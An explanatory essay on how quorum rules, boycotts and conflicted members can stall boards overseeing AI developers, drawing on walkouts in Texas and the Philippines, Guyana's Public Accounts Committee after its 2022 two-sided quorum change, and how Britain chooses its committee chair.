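# Quorum rules, boycotts and conflicts of interest on boards that oversee AI developers

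## How absent members can stop a board from acting

An oversight board checks an organisation that it does not run. Parliaments and governments have long used such boards to examine public spending or the conduct of state agencies, and several companies that develop artificial intelligence now have boards, trusts or outside auditors with a similar task. Most boards can make decisions only at meetings attended by a minimum number of members, called the quorum. Besides voting, members can therefore prevent a decision by staying away. This power matters most when the absent members have a conflict of interest, meaning a personal, financial or political stake that could bias their judgement of the organisation under review.

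Suppose an AI developer has a safety board with five seats and a quorum of three. The board is due to meet on a Thursday to review the release of a new model. Two members used to work for the company, and a third runs a laboratory that depends on the company's grants. All three say they cannot attend. The other two have read the test results and want to object, but they cannot lawfully vote without a quorum. The board's charter allows the company to release a model unless the board objects, so the company releases it on Monday.

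### Who counts as present

A boycott is a deliberate absence, walkout or resignation meant to stop or discredit a body's work. A boycotting member's absence affects the quorum count in the same way as absence through illness. This is part of the tactic's appeal, because a boycotter can always claim to be ill.

Unlike an absent member, an abstainer attends the meeting but does not vote. Abstainers usually still count towards the quorum, but this depends on whether the quorum is measured by members present or votes cast. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) describes how the minority in the US House of Representatives could once break the quorum by staying silent in their seats, a tactic known as the "disappearing quorum". In 1890 Speaker Thomas Reed began counting every member who was physically present, so the minority could then break the quorum only by leaving.

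Recusal is a member's withdrawal from one matter because of a conflict of interest. Bodies differ on whether to count the person who withdraws, and the choice can decide the result. Most US federal appeals courts rehear a case before the full court only if a majority of all their active judges vote to do so. In a 1983 case that Vermeule describes, five of the eight available judges voted for a rehearing, but the vote failed because five was only half of the court's ten judges. Several of these courts leave disqualified judges out of the calculation. One of them, the First Circuit, also requires that the remaining judges be a majority of the active judges. The same problem arises with quorums. If the invented safety board does not count recused members toward its quorum, three members who step aside in good faith stop the meeting just as three boycotters would.

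A vacant seat has the same effect as a member who never attends if the quorum is a fixed number, but a quorum set as a share of the filled seats falls when seats become vacant. The Texas House of Representatives, for example, needs two-thirds of its members, which is 100 when all 150 seats are filled but fell to 99 when two were vacant, as The Texas Tribune reported in *Texas House finally makes quorum* (2021).

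Someone also has to notice that too few members are present. In the US House, according to Legislative Procedure's *A Brief History of Legislative Quorums*, the chair presumes a quorum until a member successfully challenges it or a vote or roll call shows that there isn't one. A board with a similar custom can do business without a quorum until one of these things happens.

### The arithmetic of staying away

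Suppose a board has N seats, all filled, and a quorum of q. If k members stay away, N − k attend. The meeting fails when N − k is less than q, so k must be at least N − q + 1. A bloc, meaning a group of members who attend or stay away together, can therefore stop the meeting on its own if it has at least N − q + 1 members. A smaller bloc can stop it only if other members are also absent.

For a board of five, the table shows this number alongside the votes needed to pass a motion when exactly a quorum attends, everyone present votes and a tie fails.

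| Quorum | Absentees who can stop the meeting | Votes that carry a motion at a bare quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

A quorum above a bare majority lets a minority of members block decisions by staying away. On a five-member board with a quorum of four, two absent members can prevent any vote, even if they would lose every one by three to two. With a quorum of three, blocking a vote takes three absent members, who are a majority and could have won the vote by attending.

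In the 2003 Texas dispute over redrawing electoral districts, Vermeule notes, the majority party held 88 of the 150 seats, the quorum was 100, and 51 dissenters walked out. The formula gives the same number, 150 − 100 + 1 = 51. In August 2025 the minority walked out again over another new map. The majority party again held 88 seats, and the walkout halted the legislature for two weeks, as CBS News reported in *Texas House Democrats return to Austin as Republicans resume redistricting effort*. Attendance was around 95, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas House Democrats return to Capitol, ending walkout over redistricting plan* (2025), so the chamber was about five members short of a quorum.

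A boycott can also succeed with fewer members than the formula requires if other members are absent for other reasons. The Philippine Senate has 24 seats and a quorum of 13, so a boycott needs 12 senators. In May 2026, senators from an 11-member minority walked out over a proposal to allow attendance by video link, and the session adjourned for lack of a quorum, as the Daily Tribune reported in *Minority senators walk out in protest of amending rules allowing virtual participation* (2026). The majority had exactly 13 seats, and one of its senators was in hiding from an arrest warrant.

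A week later the two sides had changed places. The Senate president and ten allies stayed away, partly in protest and partly to keep their rivals from taking over the chamber. With a second ally now in jail, only 11 senators remained, and the Senate shut for two days until a twelfth returned, according to ABC News' *Philippine Senate reopens after impasse but standoff among senators remain* (2026). Whether 12 was enough depended on the value of N. The president's opponents relied on a 1949 court case to argue that senators beyond the chamber's power to compel attendance should not be counted, according to Laqui's *Can 12 be a quorum?* (2026). Excluding the fugitive and the prisoner would reduce N to 22, and a majority of 22 is 12. A board that has not settled in advance whether suspended, recused or unreachable members count toward N may have this argument in the middle of a crisis.

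Some bodies have a two-sided quorum, which requires a minimum from each of two groups as well as a total. If a side has s members and at least r of them must attend, the meeting fails once s − r + 1 of them stay away. For example, a board of six might have three members appointed by the developer, three from outside, and a quorum of four. Under an ordinary quorum, it takes three absentees to stop a meeting. If the four must include two from each side, two absentees from the same side are enough (3 − 2 + 1). If all three from each side must attend, any single member can stop the board. A two-sided quorum prevents either side from meeting without the other, and Guyana's parliament adopted one for its Public Accounts Committee in 2022. But it also gives each side a veto, which a side could use to avoid scrutiny.

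### Why boards have a quorum, and what a higher one costs

Without a quorum rule, a few members could meet at a time that suits them and bind everyone else. Vermeule gives the example of a body of 100 with a quorum of 51, where a minority can still decide. If exactly 51 attend, a motion can pass 26 to 25 even though all 49 absentees oppose it and it would have lost 74 to 26 at a full meeting. Quorum rules are also meant to encourage attendance, a purpose Vermeule takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If business stalls whenever too few attend, whoever runs the assembly has to go and find the others.

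The first example also shows that a majority quorum gives only partial protection. Raising the quorum makes it harder for a few members to pass a surprise decision, but easier for a few to block a vote. In Vermeule's example, if the same body of 100 has a two-thirds quorum, a proposal that 66 members support and 34 oppose will pass if the 34 vote against it, but there will be no vote if they leave. A designer has to decide which of the two dangers is bigger.

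Bentham thought surprise decisions posed little danger because the majority could reverse them the next day. Vermeule answers that some decisions are hard to undo in practice, such as those that pay out money or make information public. A board's approval of a model release could also be hard to undo. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies.

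Vermeule prefers to leave the quorum unchanged and require an absolute majority, so that a motion needs the support of more than half of all members, however many attend. On a board of five, that means three votes. Two members therefore cannot pass a motion at a poorly attended meeting, or block one by staying away if the other three attend and agree. Vermeule compares this rule to insurance. The rule's drawback is that an absent member in effect votes no, so in a body of 100, a motion fails even if 50 members vote for it and only 20 vote against.

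A submajority rule instead gives a minority the power to make something happen. Four of the nine justices can put a case on the US Supreme Court's agenda, and some international organisations let a set minority of members call an emergency session. In *Submajority Rules* (2005), Vermeule defends such powers as a way for a minority to force a majority to account for itself in public. He thinks they suit steps that a later majority cannot easily reverse, such as the release of information. He does not extend the argument to substantive decisions, and knows of no institution that formally lets a minority enact new law. On a safety board, an equivalent rule would let any two members call a meeting or obtain a test report, while the majority would still decide whether to release the model.

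### Why members stay away

The three members of the invented board could have come to the meeting and won the vote. One possible reason they stayed away is that a vote leaves a record. In a passage that Vermeule quotes, Bentham imagines a legislator facing a measure so bad that honour requires him to oppose it, but who fears offending "a protector, a minister, or a friend". He stays at home, betraying his duty but keeping his reputation.

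Bentham's legislator depends on somebody, and a board member may depend on the organisation under review. Dependence here means that the organisation controls the member's appointment, removal, pay, information or career. A company that fills the seats can choose people who already agree with it, so nobody needs to put pressure on them later. If the company can remove members during their term, they have a reason to avoid a fight with it, and each removal leaves a vacancy that may leave the board without a quorum. Pay, which can include a grant to the member's laboratory, matters most when it is large relative to the member's other income or when the company decides whether to renew it.

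A company's control over information is easier to overlook than its control over removal and pay. A member can be secure, honest and well paid from elsewhere, yet see only the test results that the company chose to share, and so may not know there is a reason to call a meeting. The prospect of a later job, contract or investment can also influence members whom the company can no longer dismiss. A fixed term with guaranteed pay protects members against removal and loss of salary, but it does little to reduce the influence of what they hope to do afterwards.

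Dependence also helps blocs form. Members who rely on the same company can all stay away from a meeting without conspiring, since each can see separately what they would lose by attending.

### What happens if the board does nothing

Who benefits from a boycott depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the board does not act. In the invented case, the company could release its model unless the board objected, so the company benefited when its three allies stayed away. If the rules instead required the board's approval before any release, the same absences would hold up the release, and the three members would presumably attend.

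If a five-member board has a quorum of four, two members who oppose releasing a model and expect to lose the vote can block the release by staying away. People who worry about unsafe releases may like this, but the company could fairly complain that two of the five members had stopped a product without giving a reason that anyone could examine.

An approval rule also lets a member who privately doubts a release but fears the company oppose it by staying away. If approval takes three votes out of all five members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against release, and the member can blame a missed train. Vermeule argues more generally that the ambiguity of absence can usefully protect members who would otherwise answer to a narrow interest group rather than the public. Bentham's objection still has force, because absence also protects members with worse motives.

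In a legislature, existing law normally stays in place if no vote is held, so walkouts favour opponents of change. How much they gain depends on the calendar. Vermeule points out that if the session has a fixed end, opponents can win by delaying until then. In 2025, Texas Democrats claimed success for blocking one special session, but another followed, and once they returned they lacked the votes to defeat the redistricting map. If a safety board can only object to a launch, the launch date can have the same effect as the end of a session, because members who stay away until then can prevent an objection. If the charter doesn't say what happens when a meeting lacks a quorum, the company decides in practice, because it has the model.

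### Parliamentary audit committees as a comparison

Boards that oversee AI developers are young and mostly meet in private, so most evidence on boycotts has to come from other bodies, such as public accounts committees (PACs), the parliamentary committees that examine how governments have spent public money. A PAC usually works from the reports of the auditor general, the state's own auditor, which in the Westminster system go to parliament first and then to the committee, as WFD's *A Critical Review of Public Accounts Committees* (2021) sets out. The British House of Commons created its committee in 1861 and many countries copied it, though ODI's *Background Paper on Enhancing PAC Effectiveness* finds that many of them now work very differently from the original. In Britain the chair comes from the official opposition, once by convention and now under a standing order. The prime minister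 also needs the chair's agreement to propose a new head of the national audit office, according to *Committee of Public Accounts (Public Accounts Committee)*, a chapter of Erskine May, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure.

The comparison is useful because members of the governing party sit on these committees and have to examine their own leaders, who often control their promotion. The committees' work of oversight, scrutiny and control is also similar to company governance. Jones and Jacobs (2017) liken it to the governance principles that the Australian Stock Exchange's council drew up for listed companies.

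An important weakness in the comparison with legislatures is that political parties compete for votes. An opposition member gains by attending and finding something embarrassing, and a governing party that keeps boycotting an audit committee gives its rivals a campaign issue. Vermeule thinks that political pressure of this kind soon forced the Texas dissenters of 2003 to return. A company's appointees answer to one employer or funder, and no rival party has an interest in filling their empty seats or publicizing their absence. Many legislatures can also send officers to fetch absent members, which no private board can do. A rule that barely works in a parliament, where voters and journalists are watching, may therefore work even less well inside a company.

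## Guyana's Public Accounts Committee: a quorum that either side can break

Guyana's Public Accounts Committee (PAC) has nine members of the National Assembly, five from the government and four from the opposition, and its chair must come from the main opposition party. After reviewing the Auditor General's report and questioning officials where necessary, the committee submits its findings to the Assembly, and the government cannot reply until it has done so. The reply is a Treasury Memorandum, which describes what the government has done about the findings, according to *PAC and Minister Edghill*, an editorial in the Guyanese newspaper Stabroek News.

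The government side holds five of the nine seats, so it can win a vote whenever all its members attend. Until April 2022 it could not stop a meeting by staying away, because any three members made a quorum. That month the People's Progressive Party/Civic (PPP/C), which had taken office in August 2020, used its one-seat majority in the Assembly to change the rule. The committee now needs its chair plus two members from each side.

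### The arithmetic of the change

Standing Order 95(6), the Assembly's default rule for its committees, set the old quorum at three, including whoever was in the chair. The motion that replaced it, Parliament of Guyana's *Amendment of Standing Order No. 82 (Public Accounts Committee)* (2022), added a paragraph for this committee alone that requires five members: two representing the government, two representing the opposition, and the chairperson.

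Under the old quorum of three, a meeting of the nine-seat committee failed only if seven members were absent, and neither side had seven members. The new rule sets a separate minimum for each side. The government must supply two of its five members, so it can stop a meeting by keeping four away. The opposition must supply two of its three members, not counting the chair, so it can stop a meeting by keeping two away. The table compares both rules with an ordinary quorum of five, which the Assembly could have chosen instead.

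| Quorum | Government absentees who can stop a meeting (out of 5) | Opposition absentees, besides the chair, who can stop a meeting (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Any three members | Not possible | Not possible |
| Any five members | 5 | Not possible |
| Chair plus two from each side | 4 | 2 |

Under an ordinary quorum of any five members, the government could have stopped a meeting only by keeping all five of its members away. The requirement for two members from each side reduced that number to four. It also let the opposition block meetings, which it could not have done under an ordinary quorum even if all its members, including the chair, had stayed away.

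It is less clear whether the chair alone can stop a meeting by staying away. The chair can if only the elected chairperson counts under the new paragraph. But Demerara Waves, a Guyanese news site, reports that a lawyer, Mr Bess, thinks another parliamentary rule lets even a government member chair the committee for a day. If a stand-in satisfies the new paragraph, the other eight members can meet without the elected chair.

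The Assembly's own papers show that it made the change in April 2022, but later accounts disagree about the date and the resolution number. Demerara Waves (2026) and Chabrol's *APNU wants PAC to review of constitutional agencies’ spending* (2026) both date it to April 2021. The government gave notice of its motion on 6 April 2022 for the sitting of 13 April, and Parliament of Guyana's *Minutes of Proceedings of the 46th Sitting of the National Assembly* (2022) are dated 13 April. The Assembly's list of *Resolutions* gives the quorum change as Resolution No. 35 of 2022. The title of the opposition's later motion to undo the change, *Notice Paper No. 261 of 2023*, mistakenly gives the number as 32, but Resolution No. 32 of 2022 approved that year's budget estimates.

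### What each side expected

Gail Teixeira, the minister of parliamentary affairs and governance, moved the motion and was a member of the committee. She argued mainly that both sides should be present when the committee takes decisions. She said the opposition had twice decided matters while the government members were absent, according to Stabroek News' *PAC session cancelled for tenth time since quorum change*. She also had a precedent in the Parliamentary Management Committee, which the Speaker or deputy speaker chairs and which already had a quorum of two members from each side plus the chair. The attorney general, Anil Nandlall, argued that a quorum exists to secure the widest participation, and asked why a parliament with two large parties would not want a balance between them at the minimum level. The Guyana High Commission in South Africa's *Following intense debates National Assembly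 passes motion to strengthen PAC* gives the government's speeches at length.

The ministers denied that they were avoiding scrutiny. The committee was then examining the accounts for 2017 and 2018, when their opponents governed as a coalition, A Partnership for National Unity and the Alliance for Change (APNU+AFC). Juan Edghill, the minister of public works and another member of the committee, said that the old quorum allowed members of a former government to sit alone and examine a record that many of them had helped to make. This was the government's best argument, because an audit committee that works several years in arrears may be examining people who have since moved to the opposition benches. The opposition members then have the conflict of interest, although people usually worry that governing-party members will protect their own ministers.

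But Edghill's argument only works if the government members stay away. As the Stabroek News editorial points out, they were in the majority and could prevent any glossing over by turning up. Even if they stayed away, the Assembly could have dealt with the problem by requiring two members from each side only for votes. Three members could then still have questioned officials, but the opposition could not have decided anything by itself.

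The precedent was also weaker than it sounded. Three was the Assembly's default quorum, and Stabroek News names the Parliamentary Management Committee as the exception, although News Room's *Motion passed to assert Gov’t representation at all PAC meetings* (2022) describes the PAC's old quorum as vastly different from that of every other committee. The Parliamentary Management Committee, whose quorum Teixeira wanted to copy, had trouble meeting as well. To explain a delay in other business, she told the Assembly during the same debate that the committee had been without a quorum for ten months, from after its meeting of 17 March 2021 until 19 January 2022 (Kaieteur News, 2022).

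The opposition predicted that the same thing would happen to the PAC. Jermaine Figueira, then its chair, said the PPP/C could stymie the committee "by their mere non-attendance". He expected government members to stay away when they did not want a particular agency examined. Ganesh Mahipaul, another opposition member, said the government could stall the review of its own spending once the committee reached it. Teixeira called the opposition's claims baseless and said the aim was to stop either side from having a "runaway train".

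### Half of the meetings cancelled

The first cancellation came on 23 May 2022, less than six weeks after the vote. Stabroek News lists eight more by the following February: 11, 18 and 25 July, 21 and 28 November, 12 December, and 6 and 13 February 2023. A tenth followed soon afterwards, when Teixeira was travelling and Edghill had gone with the prime minister to the town of Linden after a workplace accident. Vishwa Mahadeo, a senior health official, was in a distant region, and Sanjeev Datadin, a lawyer, had to be in court.

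Each of these is an ordinary reason to miss a meeting, but four government absences are exactly enough to stop the committee. Teixeira said that the PAC was not a full-time job and that her colleagues had demanding schedules. She added that she and Edghill were among its most experienced members and were there to train younger ones. Her explanation may well be true, since a committee that needs two of five busy people will sometimes fail to get them without anyone planning a boycott. But the government chose those five people, and Stabroek News' editorial suggested that the two ministers give up their seats to members with time to attend. Under the old quorum, the government members' schedules would have mattered much less, because the opposition could have met without them.

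In a different defence of the record, Edghill said that the committee's efficiency depended on what it accomplished at its meetings and had little to do with how often it met. He also wondered aloud whether opposition members wanted more meetings so that they could claim more travel expenses. His first point has some merit, since a committee can meet every week and achieve little, but it does not help with a backlog unless each meeting gets through more work. According to the editorial, Figueira had once asked for two meetings a week instead of one, and the government members vetoed the idea.

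In July 2023 the opposition submitted a motion to restore the old quorum. The Assembly rejected it in May 2024 by 33 votes to 30, according to Warrick's *Government Rejects Opposition Motion to Rescind Public Accounts Committee Resolution* (2024). Teixeira said in that debate that the opposition really wanted to hurry through the accounts without proper scrutiny, especially those from its own years in office. The vote also showed how hard such a rule is to reverse, since the bare majority the government had needed to adopt it was enough to keep it.

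The best overall figure comes from Figueira's successor as chair, Vishnu Panday. In June 2026 he said that of 51 meetings scheduled under the previous parliament, the committee held 26 and cancelled 25, mainly because government members were unavailable. Demerara Waves, which reported the count, does not say which dates it covers, so it may include meetings from the first year and a half or so of that parliament, before the quorum changed.

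The count is unlikely to cover the whole parliament. Parliament of Guyana's *Video Recording* (2022) lists the committee's 37th meeting before an entry for 12 April 2022, the day before the change. If the numbering began with that parliament, the committee had already met more times than Panday's figure of 26. Figueira also told the Assembly in April 2022 that the committee had met on every date it was supposed to, which suggests that few, if any, earlier meetings were cancelled. The 51 meetings therefore probably all came after the change, although only a dated list could confirm this.

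If so, the committee met about 37 times in the twenty months between the change of government and the new quorum, and 26 times in the roughly forty months from then until the September 2025 election, a drop in pace of about two-thirds. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as the election campaign, and Panday used the word "mainly", so the government may not have been responsible for every cancellation. But the opposition had predicted both the drop and how it would happen.

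It is harder to tell what the government wanted. The meetings it missed in 2022 and 2023 mostly concerned its opponents' spending, and a party eager to expose its predecessors would normally want those meetings to go ahead. But the committee examines the accounts in order of year, so each lost meeting also delayed its review of 2020 and the PPP/C's own spending. By the 2025 election it had finished the accounts only up to 2018 and had not quite finished 2019. Letting meetings lapse was also easy, because a government faces no consequences when an audit committee fails to meet. The money is already spent, and the Assembly can vote on the next budget without knowing how the last few turned out.

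### Audited accounts that nobody has examined

The Auditor General, not parliament, audits Guyana's public accounts, and his office has kept up. The Audit Office of Guyana presented its report on the 2024 accounts to the Speaker on 25 September 2025. Its report on 2025 reached the Speaker exactly a year later, according to The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Tax Relief Hits US$940 Million* (2026). Some reports on the backlog wrongly describe the accounts as unaudited. Dey's *Government Members A No-Show, Another Pac Meeting Postponed* (2026), for example, describes trillions of dollars as "completely unaudited by parliament". Anyone can read what the auditors found for the years since 2019, but the committee's questioning of the officials responsible, its recommendations, and the government's formal reply are missing.

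In the Department of Public Information's *Government implemented 80 per cent of the AG’s recommendations in 2023 report* (2025), the government says that no Auditor General's reports reached the Assembly from 1982 to 1992, when the rival People's National Congress was in power. This is a party's account of its opponents, but it describes a different and more serious failure, in which the public could not learn even what the auditors thought.

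The PAC has never looked at the audits of a third group of accounts, those of 16 constitutional agencies such as the elections commission and the judiciary. Mahipaul said in July 2026 that he did not know why the committee had always skipped them. The two-sided quorum cannot explain this, because the old quorum of three was in force for most of that time.

Leaving accounts unexamined has practical effects even when the audits are on time. An opposition member quoted in a Stabroek News editorial said that officials repeated their mistakes because they were not getting guidance from the committee. Problems in the 2018 and 2019 accounts had turned up again in the Auditor General's reports for 2020 and 2021. Kaieteur News (2025) reported that Goolsarran, a former Auditor General, objected to the president's claim that accountability had improved, asking how anyone could say so when the PAC had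 yet to report on six years of accounts, from 2019 to 2024. He noted that the president had chaired the PAC from 2015 to 2020 and knew that accountability does not end with the auditor's report.

### A new committee with many of the same members

The 2025 election kept the PPP/C in power and made a new party, We Invest in Nationhood (WIN), the main opposition. The new PAC did not elect a chair until 15 June 2026, when it chose WIN's Panday unopposed. Kaieteur News' *WIN’s Vishnu Panday elected Chairman of PAC* (2026) lists the other members. The government again sent Teixeira, Edghill, Mahadeo and Datadin, the four whose absence had stopped the tenth meeting. It also sent Suresh Singh. WIN's other member is Nandrani Singh, and APNU's Mahipaul and Juretha Fernandes hold the remaining two opposition seats.

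The opposition is split, and APNU now holds two of the three opposition seats that count towards the minimum. With only two of the committee's nine members, it can therefore stop any meeting, even if WIN and the government both want it to go ahead.

Panday called his first working meeting for 22 June. By Mahipaul's account, the Parliament Office told members that enough people from both sides had confirmed, but the government members withdrew on the day. Panday offered any other day that week, and the government turned them all down. Kaieteur News' *Datadin blames scheduling conflicts for delays in PAC meetings* (2026) reports that Datadin defended the delays on Facebook in early July. He said that members have commitments fixed in advance and that clearing their schedules for regular meetings would take time.

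That is a fair point about a committee barely three weeks old. It fits less well with Mahipaul's account of 22 June, because members should have known about commitments fixed in advance when they confirmed. His account comes from one side of the dispute, but a Parliament Office record could settle whether it is accurate. Fernandes rejected the scheduling explanation and said that the quorum gave the government "an effective veto over when, whether, and how quickly" the committee examined its spending.

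On 13 July the committee finally met with every member present. According to Kaieteur News' *Govt. asks PAC for more time to decide* (2026), Mahipaul called the meeting productive. APNU proposed to examine the reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022 together, so that officials from remote regions would travel to the capital only once, and the government members asked for time to think about it. Members also agreed to finish the 2019 report at their next meeting.

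### The walkout over Minister Edghill

Six days later the vessel MV Barima sank. According to Chabrol (2026), the death toll was above 100 but still unconfirmed two weeks afterwards. Both opposition parties called for Edghill to resign as minister of public works.

The PAC met again on 3 August, with a quorum. HGP Nightly News reported that Edghill came in while the committee was correcting the minutes of its previous meeting. Mahipaul objected that a minister under such public scrutiny should recuse himself or be made to leave, and Fernandes supported him. Teixeira replied that the objection was out of order and that the committee should get on with its work.

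Panday said that he agreed with the feelings behind the objection and that the honourable course would have been for Edghill to step aside. But the committee's manual gave him no power to evict a member or force one to recuse himself, and with a six-year backlog he wanted the meeting to continue. Mahipaul and Fernandes would not accept the ruling and left. That left at most one opposition member besides the chair, so the meeting had to end. If everyone else was present, seven of the nine members were still in the room.

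The opposition had complained for four years that the government could stop the committee by staying away, and now two of its own members had stopped it by walking out. The rule makes this easier for the opposition, which needs only two absentees against the government's four. But the power is less useful to the opposition, because it wants the committee to meet, and an APNU walkout delays scrutiny of government spending just as a government boycott does. Panday made much the same criticism, saying that an uncoordinated walkout risked playing into the government's hands. Kaieteur News' *PAC meeting ends abruptly as APNU members stage walkout* (2026) reports that he would have preferred advance notice or a planned boycott of future sessions, though a planned boycott would also have left the accounts unexamined. APNU did gain some publicity for its complaint against Edghill.

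The objection was stronger as politics than as a case for recusal. The committee was still finishing the accounts for 2019, when APNU+AFC was in office, and the sinking of a vessel in July 2026 had no obvious bearing on them. If anyone present had a stake in those accounts, it was more likely to be a member of the party then in government.

Mahipaul later made a better argument, reported in Dey's *Auditor General Did Not Acknowledge Audit Requests For Accountability*. Edghill runs one of the largest spending ministries, which builds roads, bridges and sea defences, and he sits on the committee that examines how ministries spend. Mahipaul accepted that Edghill could serve as an ordinary member of parliament, but not while he was also a minister. Others had made similar points before the sinking. Figueira held in 2022 that the PAC should have no ministers, and Stabroek News' editorial noted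 that Edghill had a potential conflict of interest. The argument becomes pressing once the committee turns to 2020 and later years, because it will then be asking Edghill's own officials about money they spent under him. However, Panday ruled on 3 August that Edghill is a duly appointed member and entitled to take part.

Recusal would solve only part of the problem, because it would make the quorum easier for the government to break. If Edghill withdrew from hearings on his ministry and nobody replaced him, the government would have four members available and would still have to supply two, so three absentees (4 − 2 + 1) could stop those hearings, instead of four. A recusal rule would therefore need either to let the government send a substitute or to lower the number of members it must supply. Guyana's committee has neither arrangement, and its manual does not let the chair rule on an alleged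 conflict. Mahipaul and Fernandes could therefore only accept Edghill's presence or leave, and when they left, the meeting lost its quorum and ended.

### Five years of accounts side by side

By September, members were arguing about how the committee should catch up. Edghill now wanted to combine the outstanding years. He said it made no sense for a regional official to bring a full team to the capital in March to discuss one year and return in August for another. He repeated that what mattered was what members did when they met. Panday doubted that the committee could examine 2020 to 2024 together properly, and wanted officials to answer for each year separately. Mahipaul agreed that the backlog had to be cleared, but said that the committee must finish 2019 first, and he blamed the government's absences for the delay. Kaieteur News' *PAC clash erupts over audit backlog, spending and Auditor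 General’s extension* (2026) reports that Mahipaul also questioned the plan to consolidate the reports.

The two sides had partly swapped positions since the summer. Kaieteur News' *APNU pushes for PAC work to accelerate* (2026) reports that in June APNU pressed the committee to speed up by examining the reports for 2020 to 2024. In July APNU formally proposed merging the first three of those years. In September Edghill made almost the same argument about travel that Mahipaul had made in July.

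In November the committee agreed to review all five years' spending side by side. The only account of the agreement is a hostile editorial, Kaieteur News' *Side-by-side PAC review* (2026), which argues that the government used delay to get what it wanted. It says that Panday asked for a few days to consider and that the government members refused because they feared some opposition members might change their minds. Members promised not to rush the reviews, but the editorial predicts that the committee will glance at piles of reports and sign them off.

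The editorial leaves out APNU's part in proposing a merged review, so it overstates how far the idea was a government manoeuvre. Examining several years together can help if the same faults recur and the committee can ask why nobody corrected them. The editorial's concern about time is stronger, because the committee spent years on the 2018 and 2019 reports and has now taken on five at once, covering much larger budgets. The cancelled meetings made this compromise more attractive, since reviewing each year separately at the old pace would have taken well into the next decade. Unless the Assembly changes the quorum, each hearing will still need at least two members of the government whose spending is under review, and APNU's two members will still be able to end it by leaving.

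## Disputes over who chairs and who calls the meeting

Disputes over a chair's powers involve four separate questions: who selects the chair, who convenes the body by calling its members to a meeting, who sets the agenda, and who rules on disagreements about who is entitled to a seat. Meta, for example, selected the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board. A parliament can take great care over how a chair is selected and still give the chair very little control. Vishnu Panday, the chair of Guyana's Public Accounts Committee, wanted it to meet and could propose dates, but he could not make members attend or decide whether a minister should sit on the committee.

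### How Britain chooses its chair

The governing party usually has a majority on a public accounts committee, because the seats roughly match the parties' strength in parliament. The Westminster practice of giving the chair to the opposition is meant to offset this. The governing party can still win the votes, but an opposition member runs the meetings and has a political reason to look for waste.

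In Britain, Standing Order 122B governs the choice of chair. All members of the House of Commons can vote in a secret ballot, but only members of the official opposition's party can stand, according to UK Parliament's *Election of select committee chairs*. A candidate needs signatures from 15 members of that party or a tenth of its members, whichever is fewer. Voters rank the candidates, and the lowest-placed candidates drop out one by one until someone has more than half the votes.

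Before 2010, committees normally chose their own chairs. Hansard Society's *How are Select Committee Chairs elected?* explains that this gave considerable influence to the government's whips, the party managers who tell members how to vote. A secret ballot weakens the whips because they cannot check how anyone voted, but members of the governing party still help decide which opposition candidate wins. After the 2024 election, Labour received 18 of the 26 chairs shared out among the parties in proportion to their seats, according to the Institute for Government. With a majority of seats, Labour members could have outvoted everyone else in choosing the Conservative who would examine their government's spending.

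That September they had three candidates and chose Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, a former deputy chair of the committee (Markson, 2024, *John Glen and Bernard Jenkin miss out*). John Glen, who lost, had recently been a minister. As chair he might have led inquiries into spending by a government in which he had served, and Order 122B would not have stopped him. Voters do not always have a choice. According to the Hansard Society, 13 of 28 committees had only one candidate for chair at the start of the 2019 parliament, as did 17 of 28 in 2017.

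Winning the chair brings some of the other powers with it, but not all of them:

| Power | Who holds it for the British PAC |
|---|---|
| Selecting the chair | The whole House, from opposition candidates |
| Calling meetings | The committee, which usually leaves the timing to the chair |
| Setting the agenda | The committee, which usually leaves the organisation of hearings to the chair |
| Deciding who sits | The House, and members normally serve for the whole parliament |

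The two middle rows are based on delegation to the chair. According to UK Parliament's guide to procedure, the chair writes to members with the date of the first meeting, and most committees then leave routine decisions to the chair. The last row comes from Standing Order 148, which limits the Public Accounts Committee to 16 members (UK Parliament's *Committee of Public Accounts*).

The British quorum is low. According to UK Parliament's *Quorum of select committees*, Standing Order 124 sets it at three members or a quarter of the committee, whichever is greater, and the chair counts towards it. A full committee of 16 therefore needs four members, so 13 would have to stay away to stop a meeting (16 − 4 + 1), and no party could do this alone unless it held at least 13 seats. The order of 1862 gave the committee nine members and a quorum of five, so any five absentees could then have stopped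 a meeting.

Erskine May notes that one of the 16 members of Britain's Public Accounts Committee is by convention a Treasury minister, who receives the agendas but does not attend. The minister's absence does little harm because the quorum is four. In Guyana, the opposition objected to a minister who came to meetings and questioned officials.

If a motion of no confidence in a select committee chair goes to a formal vote, it needs a majority of the committee's whole membership, including at least two members of its largest party and at least one from another party, according to UK Parliament's *Resignation or removal of chairs of select committees*. Nobody can move such a motion in the six months after the House elects a chair. The governing party therefore cannot remove a chair with its own votes alone. Guyana's Assembly requires both sides to be present for a quorum, so its rule affects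 every meeting. The British rule applies only to removing a chair, so a party that withholds its votes can keep the chair in place but cannot stop a hearing.

A chair's own party has little control over the post either. The Hansard Society notes that the standing orders do not remove a chair who leaves or is expelled from the party to which the post was allocated. This protects a chair who annoys the opposition's leaders. It would also protect one who joined the government side halfway through the parliament, which would go against the purpose of the rule on opposition chairs.

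### Do opposition chairs make a committee work better?

Nobody has shown convincingly that they do. Much of the comparative evidence comes from a questionnaire that the World Bank Institute sent to 51 national, state and provincial parliaments in 2002, after a book by McGee had opened up the comparative study of these committees. Stapenhurst, Sahgal and colleagues (2005), in *Scrutinizing public expenditures*, used the replies to look for the institutional features that best account for a committee's success. They found four:

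- a focus on the government's finances rather than its policies
- the power to investigate all past and present spending
- the power to follow up on what the government does about recommendations
- the committee's relationship with the auditor general.

An opposition chair is not on this list. The chair's party could still help in a smaller way, or help a committee use its other powers, but the omission should surprise anyone who regards an opposition chair as the main safeguard.

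Pelizzo and Stapenhurst (2006), in *What Makes Public Accounts Committees Work?*, went back to the same survey and reached a more cautious conclusion about rules in general. They found that a committee's formal powers lead to success only if its members use them, it has independent sources of information, and the media take an interest. According to *An Analysis of the Sources of Public Accounts Committee Inquiries* (2010), Wehner had argued in 2003 that a committee's usefulness also depends on its resources and the political environment. This fits Guyana, where the chair came from the opposition and the audits arrived on time, but the members whose attendance mattered did not come.

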